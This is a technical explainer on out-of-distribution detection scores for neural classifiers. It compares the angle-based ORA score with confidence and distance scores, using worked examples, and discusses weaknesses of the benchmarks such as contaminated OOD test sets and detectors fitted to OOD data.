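# Relative-angle scores for out-of-distribution detection in neural classifiers, compared with confidence-based and distance-based scores

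## What an out-of-distribution detector is given and how it is graded

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, an image classifier trained on a fixed list of classes may be given photographs of other things. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input as OOD when the score is too low. Many detectors compute the score from quantities inside the classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) proposed one such score, ORA, which is based on an angle. Older scores are based on the classifier's confidence or on distances to the training data.

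### No answer for "none of these"

A standard classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. Its last step produces one number per class and picks the class with the largest. Converting these numbers to probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities sum to one over the known classes and leave nothing for other possibilities. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) connects the problem with the closed-world assumption that every test input comes from the training distribution. Its mildest example is a food classifier that receives selfies.

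*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) treats 26 skin conditions as known classes, including melanoma, eczema and stasis dermatitis. It treats a long tail of other conditions as unseen, including cellulitis, a bacterial infection that needs prompt antibiotics. A plain classifier over the 26 classes must still assign a photograph of cellulitis to one of them. If that class is stasis dermatitis, which also reddens and swells the lower leg, the patient may go home with the wrong treatment. Such cases are common, and the medical review *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* describes rare diseases and atypical presentations as part of clinical routine.

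Neural networks often assign OOD inputs to a known class with high confidence (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, *In or Out?*, 2023). A detector should reject OOD inputs and let ID inputs through. Rejection can mean calling in a person, putting a machine into a safe state, or giving no prediction.

### One small network

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. All its layers except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called the feature, z. Real features often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. The last layer is linear. It multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b to produce the logits Wz + b, which are raw scores, one per class. Each class has its own row of W, called its class weight vector. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum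 of all the exponentials.

Suppose a photograph has the feature z = (3, 1).

| Class | Class weight vector | Constant in b | Average training feature | Logit at (3, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0) | 0 | (3, 0) | 6 | 98.2% |
| Dog | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 3) | 2 | 1.8% |
| Horse | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1.5, −3) | −3 | 0.01% |

The network returns "cat" with 98.2% confidence. It does so even if the photograph shows a lorry.

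The decision boundary between two classes is the set of feature vectors at which their logits are equal. For cat and dog, that means 2z₁ = 2z₂, which is the diagonal line z₁ = z₂. For any two classes 1 and 2, the boundary is (w₁ − w₂)·z + b₁ − b₂ = 0, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The point on the cat–dog boundary closest to (3, 1) is its projection, (2, 2), about 1.41 away.

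The ID mean, μ, is the average feature over all the training data. With equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, it is the average of the three class averages, (0.5, 0).

A detector adds a score s and a threshold λ to this network. It accepts an input as ID if s ≥ λ and rejects it as OOD otherwise. The engineer sets λ using only ID data, since nobody can collect examples of everything the classifier might receive. Demirel and colleagues follow the usual practice of choosing λ so that the detector accepts 95% of held-out ID inputs.

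### Two measures that can disagree

FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

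Here are two invented detectors, each with scores for ten ID and ten OOD inputs.

| Detector | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95, 92, 90, 88, 85, 83, 80, 78, 75, 12 | 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 10 | 91% | 90% |
| B | 90, 85, 80, 75, 70, 65, 60, 55, 50, 45 | 82, 67, 57, 47, 40, 35, 30, 25, 20, 15 | 83% | 40% |

To calculate AUROC, we compare every ID score with every OOD score, 100 pairs in all, and count the pairs in which the ID score is higher. In detector A, nine ID scores are higher than all ten OOD scores, which gives 90 pairs. The remaining ID score, 12, is higher than only the OOD score of 10, so the total is 91. In detector B, six OOD scores are lower than every ID score, which gives 60 pairs. The other four OOD scores, 82, 67, 57 and 47, are lower than two, five, seven and nine ID scores respectively, which adds 23 pairs for a total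 of 83.

For FPR95, the threshold must let at least 95% of the ID inputs pass. All ten must pass here, since nine would be only 90%, so the threshold is the lowest ID score. For detector A, that score is 12, and nine of the ten OOD inputs also pass. For detector B, it is 45, and four of the ten OOD inputs pass.

A wins on AUROC, but B wins on FPR95 by a wide margin, because A scores one ID image, say a cat, very badly. In the AUROC calculation, that image adds only nine wrongly ranked pairs. For FPR95, the threshold must be low enough to accept it, and that threshold applies to every input. In a test with thousands of ID images, one such image would not matter, but the effect would be the same if 6% of them scored that low. The 95% level is also just a convention, and at 90% detector A would accept no OOD inputs and detector B would accept three.

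*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Three of them, including Mahalanobis distance, had poor false-positive rates overall, even though their AUROC was useful for particular kinds of anomaly. On the simpler anomalies, the measures favoured the same few detectors. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) argues more broadly that researchers usually give too little thought to the choice of threshold when they evaluate detectors.

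FPR95 values are comparable only between papers that define a false positive the same way. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID as the positive class, as does most work on images, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a false positive is a clean input that the detector flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) notes that some studies set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged.

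Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, so a detector with a respectable FPR95 may still be of little use to a clinic. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and detector B runs at its 95% threshold. It catches 60 of the 100 but also rejects about 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so roughly nine in ten rejections are false alarms.

### New classes and familiar classes in new conditions

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a new class, as when a network trained on cats, dogs and horses receives a picture of a lorry. Under covariate shift, it belongs to a known class but looks different, as when the same network receives a pencil sketch of a cat. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each label given the image fixed, and semantic shift as a change in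 which the test labels have no overlap with the training labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives a driving example of each. If a car's training data contained no bicycles, it needs a semantic shift detector to flag one on the road. When the car drives into the night, the objects are familiar but its performance may fall, so it needs a covariate shift detector.

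OOD detection usually means detecting new classes, and Demirel and colleagues define it that way. A classifier trained on photographs that include cats but no lorries should still recognise a sketched cat, but it has no correct label for a lorry. Scores do not cleanly separate new classes from covariate shift, which is a change in appearance like that between a photograph and a sketch. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied heavily on covariate shift and could easily reject known classes that looked different. In the same work, a simple model of low-level image statistics detected covariate shift almost perfectly. A detector can therefore do well on OOD photographs that differ in style from the training set without detecting new classes well.

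### Training for detection, or scoring afterwards

Some methods build detection into the training of the classifier. Demirel and colleagues describe methods that train on an extra dataset of outliers, synthesise outliers, penalise steep gradients, or hold the length of the logit vector constant. These methods require retraining and can lower accuracy on the known classes. Using an extra outlier dataset also means guessing what the OOD inputs will look like.

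Post-hoc scores leave the trained classifier unchanged. Most need only its features or logits, sometimes with a summary of the training data such as the ID mean, and an engineer can add one to a network that somebody else trained. ORA is post-hoc, as are the confidence and distance scores it is compared with. These scores still depend on training, because training determines how the features are arranged. That arrangement matters a great deal for scores that use geometry.

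Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained three families of network on seven image datasets and continued after the training error was almost zero. The features of each class converged towards their class mean. Measured from the ID mean, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) for C classes (120° for three classes, about 96° for ten). The class weight vectors lined up with these centred class means, and the classifier's predictions came to match the nearest class mean. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, apply this to detection. In the limit, a training image's feature vector minus the ID mean, z − μ, is a positive multiple of its class's weight vector. OOD inputs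 play no part in training, so there is no reason to expect their features to line up as well. On one small classifier, Liu and Qin found the expected gap between ID and OOD test images long before collapse was complete. However, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite evidence that collapse often occurs on training images but not on test images, so a detector, which scores only new images, has to rely on a weaker alignment. They also cite evidence that the weight vectors of rare classes can merge when classes are of unequal size.

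The other is supervised contrastive training, or SCL, which shapes the features before any linear classifier exists. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, make two randomly altered copies of every image in a batch and pass them all through the network. A small extra network maps each feature to a vector u of length one. For copy i the loss is

−(1/|P(i)|) · Σₚ log [ exp(uᵢ·uₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(uᵢ·uₐ/τ) ],

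where p runs over P(i), the other copies with the same label, a runs over all other copies, and τ is a positive constant. The loss falls when uᵢ points the same way as the vectors of its own class and away from the rest. Because every u has length one, each dot product is the cosine of an angle, so this training works directly on angles. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the small network, freeze the remaining layers and fit a linear classifier to their output. Class weight vectors and decision boundaries then exist as in any other classifier. The loss acts on u, however, and shapes the features z only through the discarded network.

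### Confidence, distance and angle

A post-hoc score can use the confidence computed from a feature's logits, the feature's distance from a class average, or its angle to a class weight vector. Doubling the earlier feature z = (3, 1) to (6, 2) affects each of these differently. The logits double to 12, 4 and −7, which raises the probability of "cat" from 98.2% to 99.97%, so a confidence-based score rates the doubled feature as more likely to be in-distribution. A distance-based score rates it as less likely, because its distance from the average cat feature, (3, 0), increases from 1 to 3.6. The angle between the feature and the cat weight vector stays at 18.4°.

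That angle is measured at the origin, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. ORA instead measures, at the ID mean, the angle between a feature and its projection onto a decision boundary.

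## The image benchmarks and how they can mislead

Demirel and colleagues tested ORA on two collections of images, a small one built around CIFAR-10 and a large one built around ImageNet. In each, one dataset supplies the training images and the ID test images, and four others supply the OOD images. The headline result is an average over those four, so it depends on the choice of datasets and on whether their images contain none of the classes the classifier was trained on.

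### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet suites

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, each 32 pixels square. The suite's OOD images come from SVHN (26,032 pictures of house numbers), Textures (5,640 pictures of patterns such as stripes and honeycomb) and two collections of scenes, iSUN and Places365. Few of these pictures resemble a photograph of a single animal or vehicle, so the suite tests whether a detector can detect gross differences. It is a poor test of whether the detector can detect unfamiliar objects that resemble a training class, such as camels when the classifier was trained on horses.

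ImageNet-1K is much larger, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) put together the OOD suite that Demirel and colleagues use with it. Most earlier tests had used small datasets, and Huang and Li showed that good results on those don't necessarily carry over to larger ones. When they trained a network on growing subsets of ImageNet and scored it with maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability, FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

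Huang and Li's suite has 10,000 images from each of three sources. The iNaturalist images show 110 kinds of plant, the SUN images show 50 kinds of natural scene, such as forests and icebergs, and the Places images cover another 50 scene categories. Huang and Li picked these categories by hand because they were absent from ImageNet's class list. They also added the entire Textures dataset. Demirel and colleagues use 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the ID data and state that the suite excludes OOD images from ImageNet classes, which was the intention but is not fully true.

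### Near and far in OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was designed as a shared benchmark for the field, with fixed datasets and code for about 40 methods. It divides the OOD datasets into a near group, expected to be hard to detect, and a far group, expected to be easy.

For CIFAR-10, the near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show objects. The far group is Textures, Places365 and two sets of digits, SVHN and MNIST. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images, so a detector can't rely much on style to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the known classes.

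For ImageNet-1K, the near group is SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. The far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of 17,632 photographs. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which classes are "near" when the classifier knows 1,000 of them, so they sorted these datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The near-OOD datasets for ImageNet are therefore the ones on which detectors had done worse, whatever the reason. With ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, MSP has an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group.

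Many detectors have a constant that several earlier papers tuned on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 instead uses separate validation images, which for ImageNet are 5,000 in-distribution images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O.

Results from different benchmarks are not always comparable, even on the same images. Zhang and colleagues, unlike Demirel and colleagues, treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the rate at which ID images are wrongly flagged as OOD. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

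A second difference is the treatment of ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave these out when they measure OOD detection, so flagging ordinary mistakes does not improve a score's results. Users often want these mistakes flagged too, but better OOD detection does not guarantee better detection of mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the usual way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images together. The CutMix network was better at detecting MNIST digits but worse at ranking its own errors on CIFAR-100.

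### OOD images that show known classes

A more serious problem is that many "OOD" images are in fact in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of twelve OOD test sets used with ImageNet and counted those that showed an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ignoring unclear cases. The table gives their figures for the sets in the two ImageNet suites.

| OOD dataset | Images | Where it is used | Share showing an ImageNet class |
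|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Older suite; OpenOOD far group | 2.5% |
| SUN | 10,000 | Older suite | Not in the survey |
| Places | 10,000 | Older suite | 59.5% |
| Textures | 5,640 | Older suite; OpenOOD far group | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | OpenOOD far group | 4.9% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | OpenOOD near group | 41.6% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | OpenOOD near group | None, after a check of every image |

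Some of this contamination comes from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" in Places with "hay", and "honeycombed" in Textures with "honeycomb". The rest comes from ImageNet objects that happen to appear in pictures from other categories. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, and a picture of a table knife may well include a plate.

Accepting an image that contains an ImageNet object is correct, but the benchmark counts it as a false positive if the image is labelled out-of-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A vision transformer, a newer and stronger type of network than ResNet-50, recognised the oranges confidently enough for MSP to accept the image. ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that MSP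 rejected the image, which the benchmark counts as correct.

When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the FPR95 on a vision transformer fell by 19.6 points for MSP and by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis distance, a distance-based score. The contamination had hidden part of Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP, which is a problem for any comparison between families of scores.

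This contamination also limits how low a correct detector's FPR95 can be. If 59.5% of the Places images show a known class, a perfect detector set to accept 95% of ID images should accept about 57% of the Places images. Demirel and colleagues report an FPR95 of 28.01% on Places for one version of ORA. If the 400 inspected images are representative, that detector must be rejecting at least about half of the Places images that show an ImageNet class, and these rejections improve its score. Beyond a certain point, a lower FPR95 on Places is therefore not an improvement. The survey did not cover SUN, but Huang and Li describe its range of scenes as similar to that of Places, so there is little reason to expect SUN to be free of ImageNet classes.

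OpenOOD v1.5 drops Places and SUN from its ImageNet suite but includes SSB-hard. By the same arithmetic, a perfect detector would accept about 40% of SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues defined "near" by measured difficulty, so SSB-hard probably counts as near-OOD partly because of contamination rather than subtle resemblance between classes.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a remedy. They argued that no automatic filter could produce a clean and difficult test set, because such a filter would already have to solve OOD detection. So they inspected every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions shown beside it to remind them which of the 1,000 classes it might belong to. They removed an image if an object from any of these classes was even partly visible, or if they were unsure. They also interpreted the class names broadly. For example,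 the ImageNet class "orangutan" lists the scientific name of the Bornean species among its keywords, but they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as OOD, because it is also an orangutan.

NINCO's images are sorted into 64 classes, so one can see which classes a detector fails on. The best combination in the original tests, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals (ImageNet has sea lions) and 84% of the donuts (ImageNet has bagels). An average over the whole set would hide these failures. But Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes to be diverse and challenging, so the set is not a random sample of what a classifier might encounter, and *ICONIC-444* (2026) criticises it as relatively small.

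Results on more recent curated sets confirm that the choice of OOD images can matter as much as the choice of detector. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on one large transformer and reports the best result on each dataset. The best FPR95 is 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as 31,807 manually curated images from 637 classes. On the new benchmark, whose OOD images come from ImageNet's own validation set, the best FPR95 is about 64%, 3.8 times the NINCO figure.

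A supposedly unknown class can also leak into the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that correctly treated such a class as familiar and scored worse as a result. The paper proposes that a class has probably leaked if a classifier trained with labels can separate the "OOD" class almost perfectly while every detector fitted only on ID data does badly. This check flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked test settings and one of 32 clean ones.

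*ICONIC-444* raises the related concern that networks pretrained on huge datasets may already have seen images like the OOD ones. This clearly applies to SSB-hard, whose categories come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection on which many networks, including several in the ORA tests, train before they learn the 1,000 classes. It is unclear how much this exposure helps. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave a special advantage on NINCO classes that also occur in it, and found no substantial difference.

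### Measuring nearness with CLIP

If "near" is to mean more than "hard for existing detectors", somebody has to measure it without using the detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do this with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which turns both into vectors in a shared space. They pass the ID images and each OOD dataset through CLIP and compute four distances:

- The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the two clouds of image vectors.
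- The Kernel Inception Distance compares how similar images are within each cloud and between the two.
- An angular distance measures how far the OOD images lie from the nearest average vector of an ID class.
- A text distance measures how poorly the OOD images match written descriptions of the ID classes.

K-means clustering then sorts the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. The groups depend on the classifier's training data, so a single fixed list would not suit every classifier. SVHN, for example, is a mid dataset for networks trained on CIFAR but a far one for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet.

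Adding the middle group changes which detectors appear best. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, eight scores were statistically tied for best on far data under OpenOOD's two-way grouping. With three groups, one score led on the mid datasets and two others led on the far ones, so the tie came from combining mid and far datasets.

The grouping is fairly robust. Three versions of CLIP rank the datasets in much the same order, except by text distance, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier never use that distance alone. A second clustering method gave identical groups. On ImageNet, however, the grouping procedure supports only two groups. Also, a dataset that is far away for CLIP may not be far away for the classifier under test, especially when the classes differ in fine detail, as aircraft variants do.

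### Detectors that learn to recognise a dataset

A result may not hold on other datasets, even when the images are clean and the groups are sensible. Some detectors use OOD examples to set a constant or fit a scoring function. The usual safeguard is to fit on some images from an OOD dataset and test on others from the same dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, point out that this only rules out memorising individual images. A detector that has learned to recognise house numbers will pass the test on new house numbers, but may be useless on other kinds of OOD images.

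They measured the problem by fitting the same detector in two ways. Take the five OOD datasets of OpenOOD's ImageNet suite, and suppose the test is on Textures. Lee and Kang split the ID images into halves A and B, and split each OOD dataset into halves as well. In the "within" protocol, the detector learns from A and the first half of Textures. In the "hold-out" protocol, it learns from A and the first halves of the other four datasets, and never sees Textures. Both versions then face the same test, which is to separate B from the second half of Textures. Lee and Kang repeat this for every dataset and average the difference in AUROC:

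inflation = average over datasets t of [AUROC within(t) − AUROC hold-out(t)].

They ran the comparison on 11 public ImageNet networks and on six architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100, three times each. As a baseline, they devised VarRatio, a score with nothing to tune that compares a feature's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all classes. They then gave the detector more and more to fit. These are the main results, as average AUROC in percent.

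| What the detector fits | Fitted numbers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, hold-out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, picked on the designated validation set | 1 | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, picked on the dataset under test | 1 | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| A linear combination of 13 simple scores | 13 | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
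| A small network on the same 13 scores | 140,000 | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| A linear function of the whole feature | about 1,000 | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| A small network on the whole feature | 660,000 | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

Picking one constant on the designated validation set, as OpenOOD users do, causes almost no inflation in the result (−0.02 points on ImageNet and +0.01 on CIFAR-100). One small limitation is that the designated sets, OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, are also among the test sets, so one test dataset in each suite influences the choice of constant.

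The linear function of the whole feature scores much lower on OOD datasets it was not fitted to. On ImageNet its score falls from 98.91% to 91.65% on an unseen dataset. That is still better than fitting nothing, so the detector did learn something general from the OOD examples. On CIFAR-100 its score falls from 94.51% to 74.70%, six points below VarRatio's score. The gap is wider in FPR95, where the share of OOD images let through rises from 4.98% to 35.32% on ImageNet and from 26.20% to 79.84% on CIFAR-100.

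This depended far more on whether the detector could tell which class a feature was close to than on how many parameters it had. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model has too many parameters for its data, does not explain it. When Lee and Kang enlarged the network on the 13 simple scores to about 540,000 parameters, the hold-out result was only 0.34 points below that of the 13-parameter linear fit.

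They tested this by giving a linear detector the distances from a feature to every class mean, once in class order and once sorted by size. The numbers are the same, but sorting hides which class each belongs to. With the distances in class order, the inflation was 8.33 points on ImageNet and 16.83 on CIFAR-100. With the distances sorted, it was 3.11 and 6.83. To see why, suppose all the OOD training examples are plants. A detector given the distances in class order can learn to flag features near the "daisy" mean, which helps it detect other plants but not textures.

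The geometry for a linear detector is simple. Let Δ be the displacement from the ID mean to the mean of the OOD dataset under test. A detector fitted on that dataset looks along Δ. One fitted on the other datasets looks along their average displacement, at an angle θ to Δ. The separation it loses is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

with lengths and angles measured after rescaling the space by the covariance of the features. For detectors that could see class identity, cos θ averaged 0.418, so they lost more than half of their separation on a new dataset. For those that could not, it averaged 0.910, a loss of 9%. Across 274 combinations of network and input, this formula ranked the measured inflation almost exactly, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

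More varied fitting data reduces the inflation. With the distances in class order, inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.65 points with one OOD dataset available for fitting to 8.33 points with four. It was still falling at four, and neither suite has enough datasets to show where the decline would stop.

Scores with no constant to tune avoid this problem. MSP needs only the classifier's output, and ORA needs only the classifier's last layer and the ID mean. Neither uses OOD examples, so the two protocols give the same result, as they do for VarRatio. A reported AUROC for ORA is therefore more trustworthy than an equal one from a detector fitted on the same OOD datasets. Contaminated test images can still distort the result, however, and a score's designers may have looked at the test results when choosing its formula. Demirel and colleagues compared taking the largest, the average and the smallest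 relative angle on the same suites on which they report ORA's performance. In Lee and Kang's figures, picking a constant on the dataset under test inflates results by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that a single choice of this kind inflates results only slightly, although choosing a formula may have a different effect from choosing a constant.

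## Scores that read the classifier's confidence

The simplest confidence-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a small network on the MNIST digits and gave it images of random noise. On average, the network assigned the noise to some digit with a probability of 91%, which is useless as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. MSP still detected the noise fairly well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

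MSP therefore works as long as the ranking is right, even if the probabilities are wrong. But the ranking can be poor too. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and tested it on weblogs, the AUROC was only 61%. Results also vary between networks that differ only in their random starting point. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that some CIFAR-10 networks gave highly confident labels to SVHN house numbers while others did not. MSP's AUROC averaged 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, so a gap of a point or two between scores on a single network means little.

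### Five scores on the same logits

The five most common confidence-based scores are listed below, where fₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its softmax probability. Higher scores mean "more in-distribution".

| Score | Formula | Input | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest pₖ | Probabilities | Almost none |
| MaxLogit | largest fₖ | Logits | Almost none |
| Energy | log Σ exp(fₖ) | Logits | One sum over classes |
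| GEN | −Σ pₖ^γ (1 − pₖ)^γ, over the M largest pₖ | Probabilities | One sum over classes |
| ODIN | MSP after dividing the logits by T and altering the image slightly | Image, logits and gradient | A backward pass and a second forward pass |

Suppose a network with three classes produces the logits (5, 2, 1). Their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 158.5. MSP is 148.4/158.5 = 0.936, and Energy is log 158.5 = 5.07. The next table also shows the scores when all three logits rise by 5 and when all three double. Doubling the length of the feature doubles the logits if the constants in b are zero. The ODIN column uses T = 1,000 without altering the image, and the GEN column uses γ = 0.1.

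| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | GEN | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 5 | 5.07 | −2.15 | 0.33411 |
| (10, 7, 6) | 0.936 | 10 | 10.07 | −2.15 | 0.33411 |
| (10, 4, 2) | 0.997 | 10 | 10.00 | −1.55 | 0.33489 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit changes MaxLogit and Energy but not the other three scores. Doubling the logits raises all five scores, even though the feature's direction stays the same.

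**Energy.** The log of MSP is exactly MaxLogit minus Energy (here 5 − 5.07 = −0.07), so MSP discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that this level is useful. They show a CIFAR-10 photograph with an MSP of 1.0 and a house number with an MSP of 0.99, whose Energy scores are much further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11. (They define energy with the opposite sign, so low energy means in-distribution.)

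They also argue that Energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, but this argument is weak. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability assigned to the correct class. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves that loss unchanged, so the loss alone cannot make Energy track how common an image is. The case for Energy therefore rests on measurements. On a CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On Textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

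**MaxLogit.** MSP is low whenever two known classes look alike. If a classifier's three classes are two breeds of spaniel and a lorry, a photograph of a spaniel might produce the logits (5, 5, 1). MSP falls to 0.495, although the photograph clearly belongs to a known class, while MaxLogit stays at 5 and Energy rises to 5.70. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed MaxLogit for this reason. Similar classes are rare in CIFAR-10, where switching from MSP to MaxLogit raised AUROC only from 90.08% to 90.22%. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, the switch raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%, but most of that gain came from textures and computer-generated blobs. On photographs of unfamiliar scenes, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%.

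**GEN.** Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) uses a version that is very sensitive to small departures from complete certainty. The exponent γ controls this sensitivity, and DEEL's guide to a software implementation, *Generalized Entropy*, gives 0.1 as the recommended value.

This sensitivity causes a problem when there are many classes. If 990 of 1,000 classes each have a probability of one in a million, each adds 0.25 to the sum, or about 249 in total, whereas the top class can add at most 0.87. Meaningless fluctuations among tiny probabilities would then determine the score, so GEN sums only the terms for the M largest probabilities. On Swin, a type of vision transformer, GEN had a higher AUROC than Energy on all four OOD datasets, but its FPR95 on one of them, ImageNet-O, was worse, at 54.0% against 45.9% for Energy.

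**ODIN.** *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* introduces this method, which changes MSP in two ways. First, it divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying softmax. All the probabilities are then close to 1/C for C classes, and the largest exceeds 1/C by an amount nearly proportional to the average gap between the largest logit and the others. In the example, doubling the logits doubles this gap from 3.5 to 7. At T = 1, MSP is so close to its maximum of 1 that large differences between logits barely change it.

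The second change is to alter every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

To a first approximation, log S rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This sum tends to be larger for ID images, so their scores rise more. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two changes together cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet images. They helped far less when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. For a network trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and tested on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

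The ODIN paper tuned T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images from that dataset. Lee and Kang found that such tuning can inflate results, although the ODIN paper reports that the choice of OOD images made little difference. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changes the search for ε so that it needs no OOD images.

### Length, angle and overconfidence

Any logit can be split into lengths and an angle:

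fₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos(wₖ, z) + bₖ.

Here ‖wₖ‖ is the length of the class weight vector, ‖z‖ is the length of the feature, and cos(wₖ, z) is the cosine of the angle between them. In the earlier network that classifies cats, dogs and horses, the feature (3, 1) has a length of 3.16 and lies 18.4° from the cat weight vector, whose length is 2. The cat logit is therefore 2 × 3.16 × 0.949 = 6. Because confidence is computed from the logits, it depends on both the angle and the length of the feature.

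The mixture explains much of the overconfidence of neural networks. If the constants are zero, the ratio between the two largest probabilities is

p₁/p₂ = exp[ ‖z‖ (‖w₁‖ cos θ₁ − ‖w₂‖ cos θ₂) ],

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles to the two weight vectors. The part in round brackets depends only on the feature's direction. Unless it is zero, which happens only on the decision boundary, a long enough feature makes the classifier almost certain.

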